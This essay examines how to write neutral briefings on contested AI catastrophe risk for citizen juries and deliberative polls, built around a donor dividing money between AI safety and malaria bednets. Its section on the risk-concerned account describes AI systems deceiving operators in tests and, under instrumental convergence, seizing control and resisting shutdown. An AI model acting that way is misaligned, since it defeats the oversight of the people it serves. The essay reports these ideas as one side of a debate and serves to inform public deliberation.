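# Designing neutral briefings on contested AI risks for preference elicitation

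## Why people are briefed before they are asked about AI risk

Preference elicitation means asking people, by survey, vote or discussion, what they want or how they would trade one good against another. Health services use it to set priorities, and some local governments use it when drawing up budgets. If the subject is unfamiliar, the organisers usually tell participants about it first. The briefing is all the information they give before the final question, whether written, filmed or spoken. The briefer is anyone who decides what goes into it, including anyone who picks the experts.

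AI risk is a hard subject to brief people on. The harms in dispute include human extinction, specialists disagree about how likely they are, and no past case can settle the question. Many of the people who would bear the consequences have never heard of the technology.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to divide between two uses. One is work to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as technical research and advice to governments. The other is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Rather than decide alone, the donor asks a random sample of adults in a low-income country how to divide the money. These adults live with malaria, an AI catastrophe would affect them too, and donors seldom ask them about either. The question is easy to ask, but it is less clear whether the answers would mean anything.

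### What an unbriefed answer measures

In most countries the sample would at least know that AI exists. The polling company Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is measuring awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries during 2026, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents results from the first 37. *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* (Gil, 2026) reports that across those 37 countries a median of 81% of adults were aware of AI and 43% had used it, while in Malawi 12% were aware of it and 1% used it every day. In a random sample of 1,000 Malawian adults, about 880 would not have heard of AI, one of the two things the donor wants them to weigh.

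Malawi had the lowest awareness in the group. Surveys elsewhere in Africa asked different questions and found less extreme gaps. The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 3,000 people. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and Kenya and India were the only ones where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. About 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot, compared with 47% of Americans. These figures date quickly. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reported growing awareness from a newer survey of 37 countries. Still, even if awareness in Malawi tripled, most adults there could remain unaware of AI.

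An ordinary pollster can avoid this problem by reporting attitudes only for people who know the subject, as Gil does with figures for "AI-aware adults". In Malawi such a figure would cover about one adult in eight, and those adults would probably not be typical, since the Pew Research Center found that in most countries younger and better-educated people had heard more about AI. The donor cannot use this approach because the purpose was to hear from everybody.

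People can have heard of AI and still know little about it. Gallup expects that large groups in many countries will know the name without ever having used the technology, and warns that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. Using AI would not help much with this particular question either, because asking a chatbot for a recipe teaches someone very little about whether a future system could escape human control.

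People also have little reason to find out. *Deliberative Polling*, a flyer from the Center for Deliberative Democracy, the Stanford University group behind the method, uses the social scientists' term "rational ignorance" for this. Learning about a public issue takes time, and one person's opinion changes almost nothing, so it makes sense not to bother. On this view, conventional polls pick up surface impressions of headlines. A farmer in a village without reliable internet may not even have seen a headline. The farmer can still answer the donor's question by saying "half each", taking the first option or guessing what the interviewer would like to hear, and these answers look the same as considered views in the tally.

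The form of a question affects survey results even among people who have heard plenty about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys. When a question offered a middle answer, many people chose it, 37% in one case, and only 9% gave the positive answer. The surveys also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question's form. More people were negative than positive in all five, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which way opinion leans. But the donor wants a dollar figure, and the size of the shares varied with the wording.

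Revel and Pénigaud go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, arguing that the setting of a decision shapes people's preferences, so no method simply records preferences that already exist. Polls, they say, collect opinions that people have neither examined nor defended to anyone, on options that somebody else chose. They also cite sociologists who call public opinion an artefact, a blend of informed and uninformed replies to a question that could have been asked differently. If this is right, respondents have no finished preference between AI safety and bednets for a better interviewer to uncover.

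The unbriefed answer still has some value, because it is the opinion people actually hold, however thin. A briefed sample no longer resembles the population it came from, so Revel and Pénigaud call its answers counterfactual, meaning that they show what a better-informed public would think. If the donor announced that the people of the country want a third of the money to go to AI safety, most of those people would be baffled. That would matter a great deal for a law or a tax, which needs the consent of the public as it is. But a donor who wants to know what people would choose if they understood the choice is asking a hypothetical question, and the briefed answer is the better guide to it, provided that the briefing gave them that understanding.

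### Two ways of briefing people

This usually happens in a mini-public, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, uses the term for several formats, including the citizens' assembly, which has 50 to 150 members. Two other formats come closest to what the donor needs.

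A deliberative poll surveys the same people twice. The organisers first give a questionnaire to a random sample. The participants then receive briefing materials, meet in small groups with trained moderators, and agree on questions to put to experts and policymakers in a plenary session. At the end, each participant fills in a questionnaire again in private, and the organisers publish the results. The Center for Deliberative Democracy lists a European poll, in which more than 360 people from 27 countries talked in 23 languages, and three polls in Zeguo, a Chinese township where residents influenced the local budget. The Zeguo polls are the closer precedent for the donor because they were also about dividing a sum of money. All of these polls limit participants to options that the organisers fixed beforehand.

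A citizens' jury is smaller and works more like a court. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard form. Organisers draw 12 to 24 people at random within categories so that the group resembles the population. The jurors meet for three to five days, hear and challenge witnesses, and deliberate with a facilitator's help until they agree or take a vote. Their recommendations go to the relevant authority in a report. In practice, the 231 juries in the Institute for Government's count averaged 46 members, and cost about £84,000 each where the organisers reported a figure. That is roughly 1% of the donor's $10 million, so cost is not a major obstacle. The donor would get one joint recommendation with reasons, whereas a deliberative poll would give a range of private answers.

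### What the briefer has to decide

Both formats need a briefing, and a briefing on AI risk has to explain a dispute. People concerned about the risk think companies are building systems that may come to outperform people at most things before anyone knows how to keep them under control, and that the result could be a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Gil mentions researchers inside the industry who see a non-zero chance of human extinction. Sceptics think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or far off, or that testing, regulation and ordinary security can deal with the danger as it appears. They add that the probabilities people cite are judgements, not measurements, and that money does more good when spent on harms that are already killing people.

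The briefer first chooses the experts, and that choice shapes much of the rest of the briefing. A researcher at an AI company, an economist and a malaria doctor would each describe a different problem. The briefer also chooses which evidence to present first, and could lead with laboratory tests in which AI systems deceived their operators, or with past warnings about new technology that did not come true. Both accounts would be accurate, but a participant who heard only one would be missing relevant evidence.

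The probabilities in a briefing influence answers the most. Suppose that bednets save one life for every $5,000, so $10 million saves 2,000 people, and that the same money spent on AI safety would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, four times as many as the nets. If the reduction were one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, far fewer than the nets would save. The two uses break even at about one in four million. No expert has measured how much the money would lower the risk, and no participant could judge it, yet a briefing that gives a figure has nearly answered the donor's question. Even if the donor left out AI and asked only about an abstract choice between saving some lives for certain and a small chance of saving very many, the briefer would still have to specify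 that chance.

The alternatives offered also affect how people answer. With two options, some people will split the money just because there are two. Adding clinics, clean water or cash grants would draw votes away from both. A narrower AI option, such as protection against the fraud that criminals already commit with AI, might do the same. The briefer also decides whether to mention where the money would be spent. The nets would hang in the participants' own country, while much of the AI money might pay salaries in California or London. Leaving this out is also a choice, since participants could reasonably want to know it.

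The order of the material and the choice of speaker may also affect participants' answers. Participants may remember best whatever came last, or judge everything by whatever came first. A parent who has lost a child to malaria can tell the group what the disease does, but nobody can give matching testimony about an AI catastrophe. Research on health juries suggests that this asymmetry could matter a lot. Krinks and colleagues cite a comparison of two British juries in which jurors with personal experience of the issue seemed to hear an affected witness with more sympathy, while jurors without it judged the witness harshly. Two juries are thin evidence. But many people in the donor's sample will have had malaria themselves, and if the briefer excludes personal stories to be fair, the group loses the one part of the subject on which its members are the authorities.

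Briefer bias is a shift in participants' answers caused by the briefer's choices rather than by the state of the evidence. If two briefers working from the same evidence would lead the same group to different answers, at least one of the briefings is biased. A briefing can also change answers without bias, since someone who has just learned that AI exists should answer differently than before.

### Who can check, and who pays

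Participants can check the malaria half of the briefing against their own experience, because they know whether their neighbours sleep under the nets or use them for fishing. They can't check the AI half this way. The literature is technical and mostly in English, and the people who know it best disagree. An error in the AI half could also go unnoticed until long after the donor has spent the money, because the catastrophe it describes might be decades away or never happen.

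Americans who joined such an exercise would already have met rival messages about AI, from alarmed headlines to the influencers whom, as Gil notes, OpenAI uses to promote ChatGPT. In Malawi, the briefing may be the only account of AI that most participants have ever heard. A briefer from a rich country may also assume that the level of worry there is normal. Among adults who know of AI, 74% of Americans and 63% of Britons say it worries them, and seven of the eight surveyed countries where worry is most common are wealthy and Western. Yet in 25 of the 37 countries surveyed, most adults who know of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. A tone that seems moderate in London could therefore strike people elsewhere as alarmist, and one written to suit them could seem complacent to a Londoner, though none of this shows who is right about catastrophe.

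Funders can also bias the briefing. A funder of AI safety would welcome a finding that poor people want AI safety too, because it would answer the complaint that the cause is a concern of the rich. An aid funder would equally welcome a finding that people who know malaria firsthand want bed nets and have no patience with speculation. Either can get its preferred answer without lying, by hiring a briefer who shares its outlook and who then consults the experts he or she already trusts.

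Critics of mini-publics have long worried about this. According to Krinks and colleagues, the most consistent opponents of the early British health juries were local patients' groups. They feared that a health authority could steer a jury by setting its question and selecting its witnesses, and that the exercise might amount to public relations. The Institute for Government records similar doubts about whether citizens' assemblies receive impartial information, along with advocates' reply that good design can reduce the risk but not remove it. The critics described what a sponsor could do, but had not measured how often sponsors did it. The patients' groups, however, knew the health service from the inside and could object when a witness list looked wrong. The donor's participants would have no such group to speak for them on AI unless somebody set one up, and the donor is the person most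 likely to do that.

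## What it means for a briefing to be neutral

"Neutral" can describe what the briefer wants, who controls the text, what the text contains, or how it affects people's answers. A briefing can be neutral in one of these senses but not another, so anyone checking the donor's briefing would first have to decide which sense to check for.

### Four senses of neutrality

A briefing is neutral in aim if the briefer is not trying to get a particular answer. It is neutral in procedure if rival parties share control over it, for instance because each has to approve the text. It is neutral in content if it treats rival accounts fairly, and neutral in effect if it does not move answers in a direction the evidence doesn't justify.

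Suppose a malaria doctor with no stake in the result writes the briefing as honestly as possible, and asks two friends to explain AI, both of whom happen to think an AI catastrophe is science fiction. The briefing's content won't be neutral, even though the doctor meant it to be.

A neutral procedure can produce a thin and misleading briefing. Suppose an AI safety funder and a bednet charity jointly control the text, and each has a veto. The charity strikes out a paragraph on mosquitoes that resist the insecticide, and the AI funder strikes out one on failed technological predictions. Neither has any reason to mention that cash grants might do more good than either bednets or AI safety work.

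Fair content does not guarantee a fair effect either. A briefing that gives both sides equal length and quality can still tilt the answers if people favour whichever side they heard last. A briefing with a biased aim can also have a neutral effect. For example, a briefer who wants people to choose the nets might exaggerate the number of local malaria deaths to people who know the true situation and so ignore the figure.

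Briefer bias is a failure of neutrality of effect, so this kind of neutrality matters most to the donor, but it is also the hardest to check. An observer can read the text and find out who approved it. A shift in the answers, however, may come from bias or from learning, and the observer can't tell them apart without a view of what the evidence supports. Experts disagree about what it supports. Philosophers, educators and medical researchers have each developed a standard for similar situations, and all three standards help to some extent.

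### Preferences that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a test of rational desire that did not depend on anyone's opinion of what is worth wanting. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The reflection has to be value-free, so nobody may influence the person with loaded language, prestige or rewards. A desire that survives is rational for that person, whatever it is a desire for.

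This suits the donor in one respect, because no division of the $10 million is wrong in advance. A farmer and a neighbour could both fully take in both halves of the briefing and still rationally disagree, with one preferring to give everything to bednets and the other preferring to give everything to AI safety.

Many participants can picture malaria from memory, but a briefer could make an AI catastrophe vivid only by inventing a story. Such a story would help participants feel how bad the event would be but give them no information about how likely it is. Because people tend to judge likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind, the story may also lead them to overestimate the probability. Without it, though, they may never grasp what is at stake.

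Brandt's ban on appeals to prestige is also hard to follow. Participants cannot inspect the evidence about AI themselves, so they have to rely partly on who is speaking. A briefing that never appealed to expertise could include very little information about AI.

Critics have also found Brandt's idea of relevance circular. Information counts as relevant if and only if it would change what a person desires. By this test, an AI researcher's accent is relevant if it puts people off. Any trick that changes what people desire would qualify too, so the donor would need another rule for deciding what to include in the briefing.

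### When to leave a question open

Teachers have a similar problem, because their pupils know little about a subject, depend on them for most of what they hear about it, and can't easily tell an open question from a settled one. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes three rival rules for deciding which questions to teach as open. Under Charles Bailey's behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. That would make the Holocaust an open question, since some people deny it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a political criterion, under which pupils practise the debates that matter in public life even if some of the positions are irrational. Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic criterion, under which an issue is controversial if people can take opposing sides on it without going against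 reason.

Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of proof that exist at a given time, so an open question can later be settled. For example, people once had legitimate disputes about the far side of the moon, and some of these have since been resolved.

The philosopher Michael Hand turned Dearden's idea into a rule for teachers, which Tillson (2017) examines closely in *When to Teach for Belief*. Under this rule, a teacher should teach "directively", with the intention of persuading, when a claim is known to be true or known to be false. When reasonable people can differ, the teacher should explain the rival views without trying to persuade. Hand gives two reasons. First, pupils who see a teacher stay neutral on a well-established claim may conclude that evidence does not settle anything. Second, a teacher who gets pupils to believe something the evidence leaves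 open must have used something other than evidence to persuade them, which is indoctrination.

Tillson rejects both arguments. Drawing on Warnick and Smith's *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), Tillson objects that pupils may take a teacher's silence as an invitation to work out the answer. Tillson adds that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, so a teacher can persuade honestly on an open question. Hand surveyed the objections again in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends the rule. Tillson also keeps it, on different grounds, for "momentous" propositions, those where a mistake would have serious consequences. In Tillson's example, if only doctors knew that smoking caused cancer, they would be acting immorally by telling nobody.

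A briefer can apply the epistemic criterion to each claim separately. It is settled that bednets prevent malaria deaths, and the briefer should say so plainly. It is an open question whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because informed people who have seen much the same evidence disagree. Tillson would require a consensus of experts before anyone teaches a claim directively, and there is none here. That requirement applies even to a briefer who feels as sure of the danger as a doctor does about smoking. The high stakes are a good reason to tell participants about the risk, but not to tell them what to conclude.

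Much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, and a yes-or-no rule is poorly suited to questions of likelihood. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) offers a graded version, in which schools should promote belief in proportion to the available evidence. This better describes what the donor wants, but it isn't enough to determine what the briefer should write, because an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another who puts it at one in a million can both claim to follow it.

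Dearden noted that serious people may disagree about whether a question is controversial at all. Some sceptics think extinction is too speculative to deserve half a briefing, while some people on the other side think the danger is obvious. Bertucio argues that where people share no standards of reasoning, the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural one, and the majority or the loudest voices decide which questions count as open. Bertucio is writing about moral debate, whereas AI risk is partly an empirical matter, and evidence about how AI systems behave could narrow the disagreement. But the donor must also weigh children who are ill now against people who may never be born, and Bertucio's objection applies fully to that judgment.

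Hand's rule depends on the teacher's intention. Tillson objects that two teachers could therefore behave identically and only one would break it. Teachers also steer pupils without meaning to, by nodding at one answer, raising an eyebrow at another or saying "that's right" before moving on. Tillson calls this "micro-directivity". A moderator or interpreter in the donor's project could do this repeatedly despite good intentions, and a review of the written text would not catch it.

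Warnick and Smith would allow what they call "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher openly states the view that seems most reasonable, gives the reasons and asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. A donor who already favours AI safety could do the same, which would be more honest than pretending to be indifferent. But it might work badly, because people may be reluctant to contradict someone who has $10 million to spend.

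### Balance in patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that helps a patient choose between treatments. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) require these aids to be balanced, but for years they did not define the word. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (2013), a review for the IPDAS collaboration, only 12 of 40 relevant articles turned out to define it. The reviewers combined them into one definition with four parts:

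- The aid is complete. It covers every relevant option, which may include doing nothing, along with the benefits, harms and uncertainties of each.
- It is unbiased, giving equal weight to positive and negative information and passing no value judgement on it.
- Both of these apply to the format as well as the content.
- People can process the information without bias.

The last part of the definition concerns effect, and the others concern content. In *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021) revised the definition. Among other things, they added that the information should be transparent and informed by evidence, and should not favour one option over another.

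A complete briefing for the donor would cover the drawbacks of both uses of the money. For example, AI safety research might achieve nothing, and some nets will be used for fishing. The briefer would also have to consider whether to leave out other options, such as clinics. These demands are useful, and a briefer could meet most of them without settling any dispute about AI.

The standard fits less well when experts disagree about whether a risk exists, as they do with AI. A typical decision aid compares treatments for a disease that everyone agrees exists, often with results from trials. Giving equal weight to a treatment's good and bad points is reasonable, but giving equal weight to two theories regardless of their support could produce false balance.

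The rules on numbers show the same mismatch. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a consensus process with 202 voters from 26 countries moved one criterion, describing the uncertainty around probabilities, from essential to desirable. Leaving out this uncertainty may do little harm when a trial has measured how often a drug works, but it would be a serious problem in a briefing on AI risk, where uncertainty is most of what the briefer has to report. The new standards still list a clear statement of who paid for the material as essential, and the donor should include one in the briefing.

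Medicine has not measured the balance of its decision aids well. The 2013 review found ten studies with at least ten respondents, and all ten relied on users' opinions. The share of users who called an aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. For aids that set the options side by side, the range was 70% to 96%, although the reviewers point out that this shows only how balanced the aids seemed. Patients can notice a slanted tone but are unlikely to notice that a treatment has been left out. Similarly, participants who had never heard of AI might rate a briefing as completely balanced even if it left out the sceptics. Martin and colleagues recommend using experiments to detect bias and seeking the judgement of content experts as well as patients.

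### Informing people and mobilising them

Some medical writers think a decision aid may deliberately lean one way to correct a bias that patients already have. Others would keep the main text balanced and put common misconceptions in a separate section. When the evidence strongly favours one treatment, the 2013 review suggests calling material that encourages people to take it a "health promotion tool", so that nobody confuses it with a decision aid.

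Promotion of this kind exists for AI risk too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They think talk of extinction fails to move people, who avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. So they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper advises campaigners to start with everyday harms, in the hope that the resulting laws will also guard against catastrophe.

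This is advocacy because the messages are chosen for how well they move people, whereas a briefer should choose facts that participants need to answer the question. It isn't dishonest, since the paper states its purpose openly and every one of the messages could be true.

If the donor's briefer followed the campaigners' advice, the briefing would be slanted and could also mislead participants about what their votes would fund. Participants worried about jobs and children might vote for the AI option, but the money would pay for research on preventing a catastrophe, which would not protect anyone's job. A briefer has to describe the risk that the money is meant to reduce, even if the description doesn't move anyone.

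### The argument that no briefing can be neutral

A sceptic of neutral briefings could argue that a briefer differs from a campaigner only in style, because both choose what information to include.

1. A briefing is finite, so the briefer has to leave things out.
2. The facts alone do not determine what to leave out. The briefer has to judge what matters.
3. The rival parties disagree about what matters.
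4. The briefer's selection affects participants' answers.
5. A briefing is neutral only if no disputed judgement by the briefer affects the answers.

It follows that no briefing is neutral.

The first two premises seem right. The third is too strong if it means that the parties disagree about everything, since both sides would include the price of a bednet and neither would include a history of the transistor. But they do disagree about some of what to include, which is enough for the argument. On the fourth, the 2013 review notes that information "must be framed one way or another" and that people tend to ignore whatever is missing. The fifth premise is the most doubtful because it treats neutrality as all or nothing.

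Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, accepts much of the argument and draws a practical lesson from it. In *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches* (Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues, 2003), a set of comments prompted by a jury of Indian farmers, Stirling distinguishes between "closing down" and "opening up" a debate. Organisers who want to close a debate down need a result that justifies a decision, so they are under pressure to deny that their own choices shaped the result. Organisers who want to open a debate up try to show how conclusions change with the assumptions behind them, and have less need to claim perfect independence.

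The donor would close the debate down by announcing that the public wants 30% of the money to go to AI safety. The donor could open it up by publishing what people chose under different briefings, with their reasons. Handing the problem to economists would not avoid this choice, because Stirling's *Opening up or closing down?* applies the same distinction to expert analysis. Somebody will close the debate eventually, since the donor has to spend the money, but opening it up first lets everyone see how much the final figure depends on the briefing.

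In the same collection, John Gaventa told researchers "not to hide behind the mythology of neutrality". He was discussing the choice of jurors, in which the organisers had deliberately favoured farmers who already belonged to a local group. Gaventa thought this legitimate because they had explained it. Disclosing a bias helps less when it is in the briefing, because participants who know of no other account of AI cannot correct for it the way a reader of the donor's final report can.

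Gaventa also wondered whether anyone would have questioned the jury's rigour if its verdict had suited the state and the international donors. Both kinds of funder could ask themselves the same question, and their judgment of a briefing would be more believable if they made it before seeing the results. L. David Brown, another contributor, warned that scenarios can be "balanced" and still distort a verdict if they obscure fundamental consequences. An even list of advantages and drawbacks would have misled small farmers if it had obscured the consequence that mattered to them, the threat to their land.

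### Why some briefings are still less biased

A careful encyclopedia entry is more neutral than a propaganda film, though neither is perfectly neutral, and the impossibility argument ignores this difference. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), a paper on the political leanings of AI systems, accepts that complete neutrality is out of reach, but borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes ways to approximate it. It also distinguishes between a single response, a system's behaviour as a whole, and the whole range of AI models in use. A similar distinction helps with briefings, because one witness may be openly partisan if the programme as a whole is fair, just as a barrister may be in a fair trial.

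People can judge which of two briefings is less biased without being perfectly neutral themselves. Suppose a text contains only the risk-concerned account, and someone adds the sceptics' reply in words the sceptics approve. The sceptics will call the new version fairer, and an honest person on the other side will have to agree. Correcting a false figure is also an improvement by everyone's standards. If a briefing has enough improvements of this kind over another, it is clearly less biased, and premise five gives no reason to ignore the difference.

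Some pairs of briefings will be hard to rank, such as one that includes the bereaved parent's testimony and one that omits it. Medical guidance leans towards caution. A 2006 paper by Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, as summarised in *Definitions, Rationales, and Methodological Comments about Balancing the Presentation of Options*, advised leaving patients' stories out of decision aids until researchers understood their impact better. The donor could measure that impact by letting a random half of the participants hear the parent and comparing the two halves' answers. If the two halves of a large sample divide the money almost identically, the testimony had little effect on the result. If their allocations differ by $3 million, the donor should publish both figures.

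## Striking a balance between risk-concerned and sceptical accounts

The hardest part of a briefing to write is the section on whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Since 2025, prominent people on both sides have set out their views at length, so the briefer can work from what they wrote instead of their opponents' accounts.

### The risk-concerned account

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story about how the next few years might go. It ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In a 2026 summary of the group's work, Rodriguez and Cox estimated that millions of people had read it.

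The argument behind it begins with AI research. Some AI companies openly plan to build systems that can do their researchers' jobs. If they succeed, each generation of AI will build a better one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expected this loop to start within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

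Such systems would be dangerous because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training an AI to behave as people intend. The group expects other safeguards to fail once AI is much more capable than the people guarding it. The usual explanation for why an AI would harm anyone is "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to seize control and resist being switched off, even without any hostility towards people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recorded this explanation from concerned researchers, who added that competition would tempt developers to be careless.

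People who hold this account don't think catastrophe is inevitable. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI self-improvement. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. A fair briefing would mention such plans, because participants who heard only about the dangers might conclude that no amount of money could help.

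### The sceptical account

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the world. They object to treating AI as a separate species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years.

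Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. So far they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. They also want a wide range of defences against AI's dangers. Alignment is only one of these, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most important.

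The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study were arguing specifically about extinction. They held that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing every human is hard, that nobody has shown that AI would want to, and that long chains of theory are a poor basis for forecasts. Even so, one of them called a 1% risk high. A briefer who presents the sceptical view as the belief that AI is mostly hype misrepresents it.

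### Views that a two-sided briefing leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues chart the rival views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies fall in the same corner of the chart as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The number of sides in a briefing therefore depends on which question the briefer asks.

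Some critics care more about what AI companies are doing now. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who contest the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about human-level AI. *How AI Fails Us*, an older essay by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that pursuing autonomous machines tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that science-fiction scenarios spread fear without showing a path to realistic policy, though he does expect alignment failures to cause trouble. Butterick is also a lawyer for people suing AI companies, which a briefer who quotes the essay should disclose. Someone who shares these concerns might want the donor's AI money to go to victims of fraud or of unfair automated decisions, but neither of the donor's options would pay for that.

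Other people stress the harm of delaying AI's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues partly share this concern. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. The benefits could matter even more in a country with few doctors and lawyers. If some of the donor's money would support efforts to slow AI down, participants should therefore hear that slowing it may also lead to deaths.

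People who think AI is not very important seldom write about it, so a briefer who looks for sceptics among AI commentators will rarely find any who hold this view.

A briefing can't include every view. One reasonable test for including a view is whether hearing it could change how a participant divides the money. Concern about present harms passes this test, and so does concern about delay if the money might cause delay. A dispute over whether machines can be conscious probably doesn't pass.

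### Equal time and false balance

Suppose the donor has 40 minutes of film for the AI dispute. An equal-time rule gives each account 20 minutes. The briefer doesn't have to decide who is right, and anyone can check that the rule was followed by timing the film, which is an advantage when the funder has a stake in the answer.

An equal-time rule doesn't determine how many sides there are. If the briefer adds a third account, each gets about 13 minutes, and a camp that splits into two factions gets twice as much time as its rival. Equal time also favours the side with the shorter argument. "Killing everyone is hard" takes a few seconds to explain, while instrumental convergence takes several minutes, and a listener who misses one step will find the conclusion absurd.

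The best-known objection is false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or informed opinion clearly favours one. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* uses a BBC radio debate on whether climate change is real as its main example. It argues that listeners who conclude from such a debate that the question is open may be reasoning sensibly, because a respected broadcaster has given them evidence that it is. The donor's participants would be in the same position, with even fewer ways to check what they are told.

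In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether the distortion persists when people know exactly how many experts are on each side. In the first set of experiments, American online workers estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had mixed opinions of the other five. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had, and some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

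Koehler ran three versions, with about 740 people left after exclusions. In each, people who had read the clashing excerpts distinguished less sharply between good films and mediocre ones. The effect was modest. In the first version, the average estimate for the good films was 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. The standardised difference in how well people told the films apart was 0.29 in the first version, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it.

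The next experiment is closer to the donor's problem. Koehler showed 393 people one of four statements on which a panel of leading economists had voted. The economists largely agreed on two, with 93% accepting that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 86% accepting that higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. All participants saw the percentages, and some also read one comment from each side.

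When the economists largely agreed, the pair of comments made people see much less agreement and less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided.

*The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes three experiments in which false balance made people doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. It also reports that people gave the deniers less weight when a statement emphasised that consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such statements won't remove the problem entirely, since Koehler's participants had the exact figures in front of them.

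This evidence gives little reason to avoid giving both sides equal time on the central question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because informed people are divided on it. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the economists in Koehler's divided cases were split fairly evenly, and nobody knows what effect a pair of comments has when experts divide 70 to 30. Koehler also measured what people thought the experts believed, not how those people would spend money.

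The objection does apply to many smaller claims within the dispute. For instance, both camps accept that alignment is unsolved, so a debate on that point would mislead participants in the way Koehler describes.

Presenting two opposing voices can also make a wide range of opinion look like two positions. Koehler suggests that people may then settle on the midpoint, which works badly for probabilities. The midpoint between a sceptic's 0.12% and a concerned researcher's 20% is about 10%, which is half the higher estimate but more than 80 times the lower one. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find, so a participant who chooses the midpoint may end up with a view that hardly anyone holds.

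### Space in proportion to informed opinion

Participants who can't judge the evidence themselves can still learn from what most informed people think. If nine in ten specialists held one view, a 40-minute film that gave it 36 minutes would convey this without statistics. Koehler proposes a similar future experiment, in which readers would see expert comments in the same proportions as expert opinion.

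Applying the rule, however, requires counting the informed people on each side, so the result depends on who qualifies as informed and how the sides are defined. If a briefer classes everyone who puts the risk above 1% as concerned, that side will be much larger than if the threshold is 10%, even though no one's estimate has changed. Expert surveys provide estimates of the risk, but not a threshold for dividing people into sides.

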